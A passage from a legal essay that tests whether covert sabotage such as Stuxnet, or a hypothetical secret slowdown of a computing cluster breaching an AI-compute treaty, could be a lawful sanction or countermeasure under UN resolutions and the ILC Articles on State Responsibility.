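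A breach of Article II, the promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, would be far more serious. The NPT set up no court or committee to decide whether a member has broken it. Whether Iran has broken Article II also depends on what "manufacture" means. If it covers any activity that might lead to a bomb, a large enrichment programme with no clear civilian use might qualify. If it covers only the design and construction of warheads, Roscini saw no evidence against Iran as of 2013. Dawn's *What the attack on Iran's nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, has said inspectors found no evidence of a programme to manufacture weapons. Western officials suspect that Iran had a secret weapons programme until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Board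 noted in 2025 that undeclared sites had belonged to a "structured programme" lasting until the early 2000s, but it did not find that Iran had broken Article II.

Iran also defied the Security Council. The Board's 2005 resolution still described the suspension of enrichment as voluntary and not legally binding. The Council ordered it in 2006, and Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. Roscini considers it uncontroversial that Iran broke this obligation, but leaves open whether the Council may take away what the NPT calls an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. A state can therefore defy the Council by doing something that the NPT, taken alone, would permit.

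If Stuxnet was a sanction, it has to have been a sanction for one of these breaches. The worm attacked centrifuges in a plant that Iran had declared and the IAEA was inspecting, so it fits badly with a finding about undeclared material. As a penalty for building a bomb, it would have punished something that no competent body had found. The best match is the order to stop enriching, since broken centrifuges can't enrich. But the Council issued that order and had already chosen the penalties for disobeying it.

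### What the resolutions allowed

The main sanctions resolutions on Iran are 1737 (2006), 1747 (2007), 1803 (2008) and 1929 (2010). In the first, as Roscini summarises it, the Council required states to block trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear materials and equipment, and to freeze the assets of people and organisations that supported the programme. The later resolutions extended these measures and also restricted arms sales and work on ballistic missiles.

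The Council imposed the sanctions under Article 41, which covers only measures that do not involve armed force. Many international lawyers, including Roscini, hold that a cyber operation counts as a use of force if it causes physical damage. On that view, if Stuxnet broke centrifuges, no resolution under Article 41 could have covered it. Even if Stuxnet stayed below the threshold of force, whether because it did less damage than people think or because lawyers should judge code more leniently than bombs, it would still need to be among the measures the Council chose, and none of the resolutions mentions cyber operations. The lawyer N. J. Calamita, whom Roscini quotes, argues that because the Council kept for itself and its sanctions committee the power to widen the sanctions, a state that adds measures of its own can't rely on the resolutions to justify them.

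An advocate of sabotage could cite one clause of resolution 1929. In it, the Council told states to seize banned goods that they found when inspecting cargo going to or from Iran, and to dispose of them, if need be by destroying them or making them inoperable. So Article 41 measures can include destroying goods. But the clause applied only to cargo that a state inspected on its own territory, or at sea with the consent of the ship's flag state. Destroying centrifuge parts seized at a home port is very different from destroying working centrifuges inside Iran. The Council also adopted the clause on 9 June 2010, after the main waves of Stuxnet had ended.

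When the Council wants to permit force, it normally authorises states to use "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". Neither phrase mentions weapons, but every delegation understands that both permit force. The Council used the first against Iraq in 1990 and the second over Libya in 2011, but it never used either about Iran.

Several Council members said that the resolutions did not permit force. Roscini lists statements to this effect by Russia at four meetings between July 2006 and March 2008, by Tanzania in July 2006, by Argentina in December 2006, and by Nigeria and Mexico in June 2010. Although a speech by one member doesn't bind the Council, these speeches show how the members understood the resolutions when they voted. Russia's understanding carries particular weight because Russia could have vetoed each text. It seems very unlikely that Russia authorised force while saying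 at four meetings that it was not doing so.

### How the Council could have given permission

The Council could have authorised an operation like Stuxnet. Roscini explains how, and his explanation is probably the best guide to what a mandate for sabotage would look like.

The Council would first have to determine that Iran's programme threatened the peace, which it could do without finding a breach. Article 41 would then allow it to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Roscini reads this as including the internet, so the Council could order states to restrict a violator's access to it. To permit a cyberattack that destroys equipment, the Council would need Article 42, which covers military action. Roscini argues that this article's phrase "air, sea, or land forces" should extend to later kinds of forces, though a literal reader might take it to exclude cyberspace.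 He reasons that the drafters of 1945 listed the kinds of forces that then existed and meant to include all of them.

If the Council did pass such a resolution and a member then wrecked the centrifuges, that member would have intruded on Iran's sovereignty and perhaps broken other treaties. Under Article 103 of the Charter, however, members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement. According to Roscini, the authorisation would therefore remove the illegality of the sabotage, at least in relation to other UN members.

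The wording of Article 103 leaves two gaps in this argument. It refers to obligations, but a state with permission to attack has no obligation to do so. It also gives the Charter priority over agreements, but respect for another state's sovereignty is a rule of customary law, which arises from states' practice and needs no agreement. Roscini fills both gaps with later practice. The UN never received the standing forces the Charter envisaged and came to rely on permitting willing states to act instead, so courts and scholars have generally extended Article 103 to permissions. Britain's House of Lords did so in 2007 in a case about a man British troops had detained in Iraq. On customary law, a study group of the UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2006 that the Council had always acted on the understanding that its resolutions override it.

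Some scholars still reject the extension to customary law. Even its supporters accept that the Council can't override the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide. Alternatively, a state's acceptance of the Charter can be treated as advance consent to whatever the Council lawfully authorises, which leads to a similar result. Both arguments require an actual resolution, and Roscini concludes that there was none for Stuxnet.

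### The disputed return of UN sanctions

Since 2025, governments have disagreed about whether the sanctions resolutions are in force. After the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council adopted resolution 2231, which ended the earlier resolutions once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. The text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also says that resolution 2231 itself would lapse ten years after the deal's adoption day.

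It also contained a mechanism called snapback. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously failing to perform, the old resolutions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A single permanent member could therefore veto the continued lifting of sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used snapback, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, as the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports.

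Russia and Iran deny that the snapback had any legal effect. According to Anadolu Agency, France told the Council in September 2026 that the snapback had lawfully restored resolution 1929 and that the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged this. A majority of the IAEA Board sided with the Western governments by adopting a resolution in June 2026 that describes Iran's duties under resolutions 1737 and 1929 as current obligations.

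The dispute over whether the resolutions returned doesn't affect the mandate test. If they did, they brought back the same Article 41 measures as before, none of which permits sabotage. If they didn't, a state claiming a mandate has even less to rely on.

The dispute matters more for the test of breach. If the snapback worked, Iran has again been under a Council order not to enrich since September 2025. No such order was in force between January 2016, when the old resolutions ended, and that date. The explosions at Natanz in 2020 and 2021 fell in that gap, so their defenders can't use the strongest argument for Stuxnet, that Iran was defying a Council order.

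### Permission by implication

The United States and Britain also lacked an express mandate when they attacked Iraq in 1998 and 2003. In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the Council authorised "all necessary means" in resolution 678 to drive Iraq out and restore peace in the area. The following April, in resolution 687, it set ceasefire terms that included Iraq's disarmament under inspection. In December 1998, after inspectors had complained of obstruction, the two governments bombed Iraq for four days. In March 2003 they invaded, with Australia and others.

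Their legal argument was roughly the same both times. They argued that the ceasefire had suspended the 1990 permission without ending it. Iraq then broke the ceasefire terms, as the Council had declared, most clearly in resolution 1441 of November 2002, which found Iraq in "material breach". In their view, the breach revived the permission, so states could act on it without a new vote.

Many governments and most international lawyers rejected this, and their reasons seem fairly strong. The Council had given its permission in order to free Kuwait. It had also set the ceasefire terms, so one would expect the Council, not two of its members, to decide when the ceasefire was over. When the Council adopted resolution 1441, the American ambassador assured the other members that it contained no "hidden triggers". Britain and the United States later sought another resolution but gave up when they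 could not get the votes.

Even if the argument were sound, it would not justify Stuxnet, because it relies on reviving an earlier permission to use force, and the Council never gave one for Iran. The most anyone could revive is an asset freeze. In resolution 1737, the Council also underlined that "further decisions will be required" if more measures proved necessary, which comes close to explicitly refusing to let members decide on those measures themselves.

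The governments that acted in Iraq also openly acknowledged their actions. They sent letters to the Council citing the resolutions they relied on, and other members could answer them. To claim an implied mandate, a state has to admit what it did and identify its authority for doing it, so a state that denies the sabotage can't make the claim at all.

### Approval after the fact

A regime might also approve an act afterwards that it never authorised. The standard example is Liberia, where the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent troops in August 1990, during a civil war, without the Council's permission. Article 53 of the Charter requires that permission before a regional organisation takes enforcement action. In January 1991 the Council's president issued a statement commending the West African governments' efforts. In November 1992 the Council commended ECOWAS again in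 resolution 788 and imposed an arms embargo on Liberia.

Some lawyers regard this as authorisation after the event. Others reply that commending an action does not authorise it, and that ECOWAS may not have needed permission anyway, because it could claim the consent of Liberia's president. The Council avoided saying which view is correct, so it is hard to be sure. It is enough here to take the first, more generous view and ask what made approval possible.

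ECOWAS had announced the operation, named the force and stated its aims, so the Council knew what it was praising. The Council also gave its approval practical effect by exempting weapons meant solely for the ECOWAS force from the arms embargo, which it could not have done if nobody had admitted to sending the force.

English commercial law has a close parallel. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a corn dealer bought wheat at a higher price than a firm had allowed. The dealer intended to buy partly on the firm's behalf but didn't tell the seller. The firm approved the purchase the next day but then failed to take the wheat, and the seller sued it. The House of Lords held that the firm's approval had no effect, because a firm can adopt a bargain only if the person who made it claimed at the time to be acting for the firm.

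The reasoning carries over quite well to the Security Council, though the Council isn't bound by the English law of contract and could no doubt adopt a looser rule. The people who attacked Natanz may have thought they were enforcing the NPT. But if they told nobody, the Council could see only broken machinery, and had no act done in the regime's name to approve or reject.

If the Council approved the damage without knowing who had caused it, it would also be backing the conduct of an unknown party, whose operations might still be going on.

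The Council's adoption of resolution 1929 can't count as approval of Stuxnet, because the resolution passed in June 2010 and the worm became public only in September. A member that voted for tougher sanctions can't have been endorsing an operation it had never heard of, and any member that did know kept it from the others. In September 2012, as Roscini records, Iran's foreign minister urged the Council to act against states that carried out cyberattacks and sabotage on nuclear facilities. The Council neither did so nor declared the attacks justified.

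### When the Council is deadlocked

Defenders of unilateral action often argue that members agreed to leave enforcement to the Council on condition that the Council would work. If a veto stops it from working, they say, members are again free to act alone.

The Security Council process on Iran was functioning during the years of Stuxnet. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, and Russia and China voted for all of them. Some governments no doubt thought the sanctions too weak, but the Council still made a decision when it chose milder measures than a member wanted.

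The argument has more force today, when Russia and China deny that the sanctions exist and vetoed even the panel that was to monitor them. But the Charter's ban on force contains no exception for a blocked Council. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar plea in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). Mines in Albanian waters had killed British sailors, and the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. Britain defended this as self-help. Although Britain had been wronged and had acted openly, the Court held that international law had no place for such a right of intervention, "whatever be the present defects in international organization".

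A deadlock in the Council may leave states freer to take measures short of force. Roscini follows the jurist Linos-Alexander Sicilianos, who argues that states not directly injured by a breach may take countermeasures only if the Council fails to act. Once the Council has imposed sanctions, these states may do only what is needed to carry them out. On this view, each state that takes countermeasures during a deadlock does so on its own authority.

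In 1950 the UN General Assembly resolved, in *Uniting for Peace*, that it could recommend collective measures when a veto blocked the Security Council. A state that wants some form of common approval for acting against Iran can therefore ask for a vote that nobody can veto. The Assembly can only recommend, and it is doubtful that it could make destructive sabotage lawful, but a recommendation would at least be a public decision by the members.

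Governments can also form smaller monitoring groups. After Russia ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, several states set up their own team. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States might do the same for Iran. Such a team would have no mandate from the Council, but it would publish its reports under its members' names, so Iran would know whom to answer.

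## Does the act meet the rules on countermeasures?

A state that sabotages a violator without a mandate can still argue that it took a countermeasure in the common interest. This is probably its best legal argument, because the law of countermeasures excuses some otherwise unlawful acts and doesn't require permission from a common body. Lawyers used to call countermeasures reprisals. An arbitration tribunal was among the first to use the newer term, in 1978, and the International Court of Justice adopted it in 1980, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024).

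The main statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a group of 34 experts who advise the UN General Assembly on writing down and developing international law. It explained each article in a commentary, *State responsibility* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty. Dias (2024) reports in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* that most governments that commented on the drafts accepted the right to take countermeasures as customary law, but many questioned some of the conditions.

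Two examples illustrate how the conditions apply. The first is planting code that wrecks centrifuges, as Stuxnet did. In the second, which is hypothetical, a treaty caps the computing power that any member may use to train an AI model, and one member exceeds the cap. Another member secretly plants code that halves the speed of the violator's computing cluster (a large group of linked machines) and can later remove the code without lasting damage.

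A legal adviser would first ask whether either act needs a justification. States need none for unfriendly but lawful acts, such as recalling an ambassador or ending voluntary aid, which lawyers call retorsion. Roscini regards an attack like Stuxnet as at least a violation of sovereignty, and also as unlawful intervention if the attacker meant to coerce. The slowdown is less clear. Britain's Attorney General argued in 2018 that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention, so on the British view a mild slowdown might break no rule. But halving the speed of a government's cluster to make that government change course looks rather like coercion, so a cautious adviser would want a justification ready.

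### Who may act

The Articles require a real breach, not just a sincere belief in one. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that relies on its own assessment acts at its own risk and is itself responsible if it is wrong, though Dias notes suggestions that good faith might count in mitigation. A finding of breach by an inspection agency's board is therefore useful evidence for the saboteur, though the law of countermeasures doesn't require such a finding.

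The next condition is harder to meet. Article 42 gives the full right to respond only to an "injured" state, and a state can qualify in three ways:

- The violator owed the duty to that state individually, as in a treaty between two countries.
- The violator owed the duty to a group, and the breach "specially affects" that state. The commentary gives the example of a coastal state whose beaches suffer from illegal pollution of the high seas.
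- The violator owed the duty to a group, and the breach radically changes the position of all the other members, because each keeps its promise on condition that the rest do.

The commentary gives a disarmament treaty as an example of the last. But Roscini argues that Iran wouldn't injure every member of the NPT by building a bomb, because the five recognised nuclear powers don't share the promise not to make nuclear weapons. A breach by Iran can't change how the United States performs that duty, because the United States doesn't have it. So the breach doesn't change the position of *all* the other members, and Article 42 isn't satisfied.

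This reading fits the text and the commentary's view that the category should be narrow. But it is strange to say that Saudi Arabia isn't injured because the United States already has nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia has made the same promise as Iran, and its willingness to keep it may well depend on whether Iran does. A neighbour within missile range might also claim to be specially affected, like the state with the polluted beaches. Roscini rules this out with little argument, while the commentary leaves the question to be decided case by case.

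Even on a more generous reading, the two states that observers suspect of Stuxnet would have difficulty justifying it as a countermeasure. The United States is a nuclear power, and Israel never joined the NPT, so Iran owes Israel nothing under the treaty.

Iran's other breaches don't do much to help the states behind the sabotage justify it as a countermeasure. If Iran owes the duty to comply with safeguards only to the IAEA, as Roscini is inclined to think, then the agency is the injured party. Iran's defiance of the Security Council broke a duty to all UN members, but in Roscini's view it didn't specially affect any of them.

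The hypothetical cap on computing power is an easier case than the NPT. It binds every member in the same way, and each has a reason to hold back only while its rivals do. It is therefore closer to the Commission's example of a disarmament treaty, and any member could probably claim to be injured by a serious breach. The breach has to change everyone's position radically, so a trivial overshoot wouldn't be enough. The treaty could also take away the right to use countermeasures, because special rules displace the general ones under Article 55. If the members had agreed that nobody may retaliate without prior authorisation, as in the World Trade Organization, the slowdown would not qualify as a countermeasure. The NPT has no such clause, and Roscini concludes that its parties keep whatever general rights they have.

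### Acting for the common interest

States that are not injured have weaker rights. Under Article 48, any state in a group may hold a violator responsible for breaking a duty that protects the group's collective interest. That state can demand that the violator stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and repair the harm for the benefit of those who suffered it.

The commentary illustrates the difference with the *Wimbledon*, a steamship that Germany refused passage through the Kiel Canal in 1921, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to all nations. France, whose national bore the loss, won damages. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration that Germany had broken the treaty.

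Japan went to court. Article 54 preserves the right of states in Japan's position to take "lawful measures" against the violator, but leaves open whether they could take countermeasures instead of going to court. The Commission thought the practice embryonic and controversial, and left the question to the later development of the law.

Governments have since taken different positions, mostly in statements about cyber operations:

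- Estonia's president said in 2019 that states which are not directly injured may take countermeasures in support of one that is, and New Zealand said in 2020 that it was open to the idea.
- Poland in 2022 and Ireland in 2023 accepted countermeasures in the general interest, in particular against breaches of the most fundamental rules, such as the ban on aggression.
- Costa Rica accepted them in 2023, both for breaches of duties owed to all states and at an injured state's request.
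- France rejected collective countermeasures in 2019.
- Canada said in April 2022 that it did not yet see enough state practice to conclude that the law permits them.

In May 2024 Dias judged that there was still too little evidence of such a right, although support was growing, largely because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After the invasion, many governments that Russia had not attacked froze the Russian central bank's reserves. The European Union made its freeze indefinite in December 2025. Lawyers disagree about whether the freeze is a countermeasure, partly because governments seldom use the label. If it is one, it is the most important recent precedent for acting in the common interest.

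The precedent doesn't extend easily to sabotage. Governments announced the freezes, published the legal texts and can lift the freezes later. Aggression is also a graver wrong than a failure to account for uranium, and the Polish and Irish positions give the clearest support in cases as grave as aggression. A state that wrecked centrifuges for the good of the NPT's members would be relying on a disputed right in a case that some supporters of that right might not accept.

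It is safer for an uninjured state to help an injured state take its own countermeasures. Dias finds that this is allowed as long as the help doesn't break international law in some other way. If Saudi Arabia is injured, the United States might lend it expertise, but the countermeasure would then be Saudi Arabia's, and Saudi Arabia would have to meet all the other conditions.

### No force, and no more than the breach deserves

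Article 50 bars countermeasures that involve force. Roscini and many others hold that physical damage caused by code counts as force. If they are right and Stuxnet broke centrifuges, it can't have been a countermeasure, no matter which state was injured or how serious the breach was. Dias takes the ban to cover even minor uses of force, though some scholars disagree.

Roscini rejects an argument for treating some cyberattacks more leniently than conventional force. The argument starts from a 1988 proposal by Romana Sadurska, a legal scholar, that states in practice regard a threat of force as a lesser wrong than force itself because it does less harm. A cyberattack that breaks machines and kills nobody could be seen the same way, especially when the alternative is an air raid. But the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be,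 so the law doesn't treat threats more leniently than force, as the analogy requires. Roscini allows that the law might come to tolerate such attacks, but finds that it hasn't yet.

The saboteur could not easily claim self-defence either. Making a nuclear weapon is not an armed attack, and Roscini would allow force only when an attack with one has begun or is about to begin. Even if that claim succeeded, the state would be protecting its own security rather than imposing the regime's sanction.

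The slowdown probably isn't a use of force if nothing breaks. Lawyers are less sure whether severe disruption without damage counts as force, so an adviser would want to know what else runs on the cluster. Article 50 also protects fundamental human rights, and Dias points out that the rights to life and health increasingly depend on computers. Slowing a cluster that only trains models is very different from slowing one that also handles a hospital's records. Article 50 also rules out killing nuclear scientists as a countermeasure, because no emergency allows a state to suspend the right to life.

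Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach is and what rights are at stake. The commentary discusses two cases. In the 1978 arbitration, France had refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure was somewhat harsher, but the tribunal accepted it because an important principle of aviation policy was at stake. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, a response to Hungary wrongly abandoning a joint dam project on the river. The Court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

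On these precedents, Stuxnet might be proportionate. It hit the activity that the Council had ordered Iran to stop, and commentators more readily accept a measure in the same field as the breach. Its designers also took some care. According to Roscini, the worm stayed inactive on computers that lacked the particular Siemens software used at Natanz, could spread from each infected machine to only three others, and was set to erase itself on 24 June 2012.

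Stuxnet spread to computers outside Natanz. A countermeasure excuses an unlawful act only towards the state that broke the treaty, so if planting harmless copies on a third country's computers is unlawful, the saboteur can't excuse it as a countermeasure. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of international law and cyber warfare, reports that its experts couldn't agree on whether planting such copies is unlawful.

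A slowdown could be more exactly proportionate than most countermeasures. If a cluster is running at twice the treaty's cap, code that halves its speed brings it down to the cap. But the saboteur would need to know a good deal about the cluster to get this right.

Some governments, including the United States, Ireland and Japan, have wanted to judge proportionality partly by what it takes to make the violator comply. This test would help a saboteur facing a stubborn state, because a long refusal to comply could justify heavier damage. The Commission rejected the test because a measure can be necessary to obtain compliance and still be out of proportion to the injury.

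### Why "sanction" and "countermeasure" pull apart

Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only to induce the violator to stop the breach and repair the harm. The measures must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. According to the Commission's commentary, inflicting irreparable damage "could amount to punishment or a sanction for non-compliance, not a countermeasure".

This remark makes it harder to argue that sabotage can be the regime's sanction under the law of countermeasures. The passage uses "sanction" to mean a penalty, whereas a regime's sanction, such as a trade embargo, may aim only at compliance. But a state without a mandate must limit itself to pressure that it can lift. The more its act looks like a penalty for what the violator has done, the weaker its excuse becomes. To destroy a violator's equipment as a penalty, a regime needs a source of authority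 other than the Articles, such as the Security Council.

A World Trade Organization panel made a similar distinction in a 2005 dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks. The panel observed that the Articles refer to inducing compliance, not to enforcement, according to *Countermeasures*, a reprint of the commentary with later court decisions.

Not everyone on the Commission accepted the distinction between punishing a state and inducing it to comply. In a United Nations record of the Commission's debate in 2000, one speaker objected that countermeasures could be punitive, meant to serve the injured state's political or economic purposes. The objection seems right about motives. A government can want both revenge and compliance, and outsiders can't easily tell which it wants more. If the measure is open, they can at least see whether the government ends it once the violator meets its demands.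 If it is deniable sabotage, they can judge only by the damage, and permanent damage suggests punishment.

It is uncertain whether wrecking centrifuges fails the test of reversibility. Under Article 49, a countermeasure should allow the state taking it to resume performing its own obligations later. Read literally, this is easy to satisfy, since a state can go back to respecting Iran's sovereignty after breaking the centrifuges. But the commentary refers to countermeasures that are themselves reversible, as did the International Court of Justice in the Danube case, though the court didn't need to decide the point.

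The rule applies only "as far as possible", which Dias reads as requiring a reversible measure only if an effective one is available. Roscini suggests that flooding a system with requests, which overloads it temporarily, would generally be preferable to code like Stuxnet, but this wouldn't have worked on the offline control system at Natanz. A defender could add that Iran was able to buy or build new centrifuges, and did. On balance the destruction still looks more like punishment than pressure, but a court could reasonably disagree.

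The slowdown is much easier to reverse, because the cluster returns to full speed once the code is removed. The lost weeks of training don't come back, but neither does the revenue an airline loses when another state suspends its flights, and nobody thinks that loss makes the suspension unlawful.

Secrecy is a different problem for both acts, because it is hard to induce a state to comply when it doesn't know that anyone is applying pressure. As long as Stuxnet's false readings deceived the operators, Iran had fewer working machines but no new reason to stop enriching.

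The best reply is Dias's argument that "induce" can include securing compliance directly. A state under cyberattack may disable the server the attack comes from, and it would be pedantic to object that it should have persuaded the attacker to stop. Similarly, a slowdown that holds a cluster to the cap ends the breach for as long as the slowdown lasts. This reading is plausible, although the wording of Article 49 fits persuasion better. A countermeasure must also end when the violator has met its obligations, so the saboteur would have to watch for real compliance and then remove the code. A secret slowdown that continued after the violator complied would be a new wrong, and the violator might never learn of it.

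### What the state must say first

Before a state takes countermeasures, Article 52 requires it to call on the violator to stop or repair the breach, notify the violator of its decision, and offer to negotiate. The state may skip the notice and the offer for "urgent countermeasures" that are necessary to preserve its rights. If the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, the state must suspend its countermeasures.

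The demand is the easier requirement to meet. Dias finds that it needs no special form and that a general condemnation may be enough, including one in a Security Council resolution. In 1992 Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, then leading the Commission's work on the subject, surveyed past incidents and found that states had nearly always made a demand first. In the few urgent cases where they hadn't, they were usually already in an open dispute, so a new demand would have been unnecessary.

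Some of the steps in Article 52 had probably taken place before Stuxnet, although Roscini writes that they had not. By 2009 the Council had repeatedly ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and the United States and five other powers had offered talks. On Dias's more relaxed standard, these counted as a demand and an offer to negotiate. But Iran had received no notice that anyone would take countermeasures.

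Governments disagree most about this notice. Britain's Attorney General said in 2018 that a state is not always legally obliged to give it, because international law could not sensibly require a country to expose highly sensitive capabilities in defending itself. Roy Schöndorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general, said in 2020 that there is no absolute duty to announce a cyber countermeasure in advance, since doing so could make it useless. The United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica would also drop the prior demand in exceptional urgent cases. France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland have said that urgency can excuse the notice, but have not mentioned the demand.

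The Czech Republic, by contrast, said in 2024 that the demand applies in cyberspace as strictly as elsewhere. China, Cuba and Brazil have objected to cyber countermeasures more broadly, and China has warned that they could increase confrontation. Dias takes the middle position that a state must generally give notice, but may act first if notice would defeat the purpose and the chance of a peaceful settlement isn't lost. It can notify the violator and offer talks afterwards.

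The British and Israeli argument about prior notice is persuasive, because a warning that code is about to enter a particular plant would let the plant's engineers keep it out. This justifies delaying notice or keeping it vague, but not staying silent for years after the operation has ended. Neither government's statement establishes that a state may take a countermeasure and then deny for ever that it did so.

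Urgency also does little to justify Stuxnet's lack of warning, because its planners reportedly had about three years to give one. It is a better justification for the slowdown if the forbidden training run will finish in a few weeks.

Drawing on the jurists Yuji Iwasawa and Naoki Iwatsuki, Roscini argues that even when a state must give notice, it need not reveal the content or timing of its measures. A government could therefore announce that it will take countermeasures unless enrichment stops, without mentioning code, centrifuges or dates. Roscini concludes that Article 52 leaves some room for covert action.

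A government that gives a vague warning can still conceal how it got in and which failures it caused. But it probably can't plausibly deny involvement unless it gives the warning in private and the target keeps quiet about it. Once warned, the target will suspect the government whenever a machine fails, even if the machine was merely badly made.

### Members who were not told

The debate about notice concerns only the target, but a state that claims to act in the members' common interest also has to consider the other members.

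Article 48 doesn't require a member to ask the other members first. The commentary says explicitly that states entitled to invoke a violator's responsibility need not act together. So a defender of secrecy can fairly say that each member has its own legal right to defend the common interest and doesn't need a committee's approval to use it.

A state acting under Article 48 must give the violator notice of its claim, just as an injured state must. If it asks for more than a declaration and an end to the breach, it may also have to show that it is acting in the injured party's interest, according to the commentary. Both requirements depend on somebody being able to identify and question the state. Most members might have preferred another year of inspections to a wrecked plant, but if nobody tells them who acted or why, they can't disown the act, and the saboteur's belief that it served them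 remains untested.

Under section 681 of the German Civil Code, someone who looks after another person's affairs without instructions must tell that person as soon as practicable and, unless waiting is dangerous, leave the next decision to them. If a neighbour broke your window to shut off a burst pipe while you were away, then denied ever having been there, they might have saved your floor, but you would have good reason to doubt any claim that they acted on your behalf. International law has no exact equivalent of this rule, so the comparison isn't proof. It does suggest that someone who acts urgently may tell the people concerned afterwards, but must still tell them.

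Secrecy also weakens the right the saboteur relies on. Customary law develops from what states do and from their belief that the law allows it. A government that breaks centrifuges and denies it sets no precedent for other states to accept or dispute, unlike the governments that froze Russian reserves. For the same reason, Roscini doesn't treat other states' silence about Stuxnet as acceptance.

### The two acts compared

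The table is based on the assumptions that the centrifuge code resembles Stuxnet, that one of Stuxnet's suspected authors launched the code, and that the slowdown comes from a member of a treaty that binds all its members equally.

| Condition | Code that wrecks centrifuges | Reversible slowdown of a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A real breach (Article 49) | Met, at least by Iran's defiance of the Council | Met, by assumption |
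| A right to act (42, 48, 54) | Probably not met | Probably met, if the breach is serious and the treaty leaves the right intact |
| No force (50) | Not met, if machines broke | Probably met, if nothing breaks |
| Other protected rights (50) | Probably met, if nobody is hurt | Met, if no hospital or similar service depends on the cluster |
| Proportion (51) | Arguable | Met, if the code only restores the cap and spares third parties |
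| Aim of compliance (49) | Doubtful | Met, if the code comes out when the violator complies |
| Reversibility (49) | Doubtful | Largely met |
| Prior demand (52) | Probably met, through the Council's orders | Met, if a member or a treaty body has made one |
| Notice (52) | Not met | Not met if the state stays silent for good; perhaps met if the case is urgent and notice follows |
| Openness to the members it claims to act for | Not met | Not met while the act is secret; not needed if the state acts only as an injured party |
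| Result | Unlawful | Possibly lawful, but not if it stays deniable for good |

If the centrifuge code broke the machines, the ban on force alone rules it out as a countermeasure, even if the state had followed the procedural rules. The slowdown fails mainly because the state stays silent, which it could fix by giving a vague warning beforehand or an explanation soon afterwards. Even then, the slowdown would pass only the test of lawful form, because the regime would still not have mandated it.

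## How unclaimed sabotage looks to the other members

Most members of a treaty learn about sabotage from news reports that machines have broken at a suspect plant, and perhaps that unnamed officials blame a particular government. They then have to work out whether the damage was an accident, part of a private quarrel, or a penalty under rules they agreed to. Two of the five tests, recognisable meaning and someone who answers for the act, depend on whether they can tell. Their conclusions also affect the regime's legitimacy, which depends on members believing that its own bodies decide who has broken the rules.

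### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a plant breaks down in a state that many members suspect of illegal enrichment. A member with no inside information considers three explanations: an accident, sabotage by a rival for its own advantage, and sabotage meant to enforce the treaty. It starts by giving these probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and a reader who dislikes them can substitute others.)

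The member then learns that only the enrichment machines failed, a few weeks after the inspection agency's board had found the state in breach. An accident would seldom look like this, so the member puts the chance of seeing these details at 0.1 if the cause was an accident. A rival might well pick the same machines and use the finding as cover, so the member puts the chance at 0.5 if a rival did it. The chance is 0.8 if the saboteur wanted to enforce the treaty.

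To update its view, the member multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, which gives 0.05, 0.20 and 0.08, then divides each result by their total, 0.33. Enforcement rises from 10% to only about 24%, and rivalry is now the most likely explanation, at about 61%.

Next, suppose the regime's council, its highest political body, announces that it ordered the act. The council would be very unlikely to say this if the act were an accident (probability 0.01) or a rival's private operation (0.02), but it might well say it if the act were real enforcement (0.6). The same calculation now gives a probability of about 91% that the act was enforcement.

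| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of such a failure | Probability after the failure | Chance of the council's statement | Probability after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 50% | 0.1 | 15% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Rival's own advantage | 40% | 0.5 | 61% | 0.02 | 8% |
| Enforcement | 10% | 0.8 | 24% | 0.6 | 91% |

More careful sabotage could not have replaced the council's work. Even if enforcers always produced this kind of failure, so that the 0.8 probability became 1, enforcement would be only 29% likely as the explanation. Precision helps the member rule out an accident, but it doesn't help the member tell an enforcer from a rival, because both want to break the same machines.

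A statement from the saboteur would also be weaker evidence of enforcement than one from the council, because a rival has a strong reason to claim that it was upholding the treaty. If a rival would make this claim with a probability of 0.3 and a true enforcer with a probability of 0.5, and nobody would make it about an accident, the claim raises the probability of enforcement from 24% to only 40%. The council's statement is stronger evidence only as long as members trust the council. If they think there is a 0.2 chance that it would cover for a friendly government by claiming that government's private operation as enforcement, its statement raises their estimate to 54% instead of 91%.

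The council's silence is also evidence. On these numbers, a council that had ordered the sabotage would have a 40% chance of staying silent, while one that hadn't would almost always stay silent. So if months pass without a statement from the council, the probability that the sabotage was enforcement falls from 24% to about 12%. It would stay at 24% only if members knew that the council never comments on such acts.

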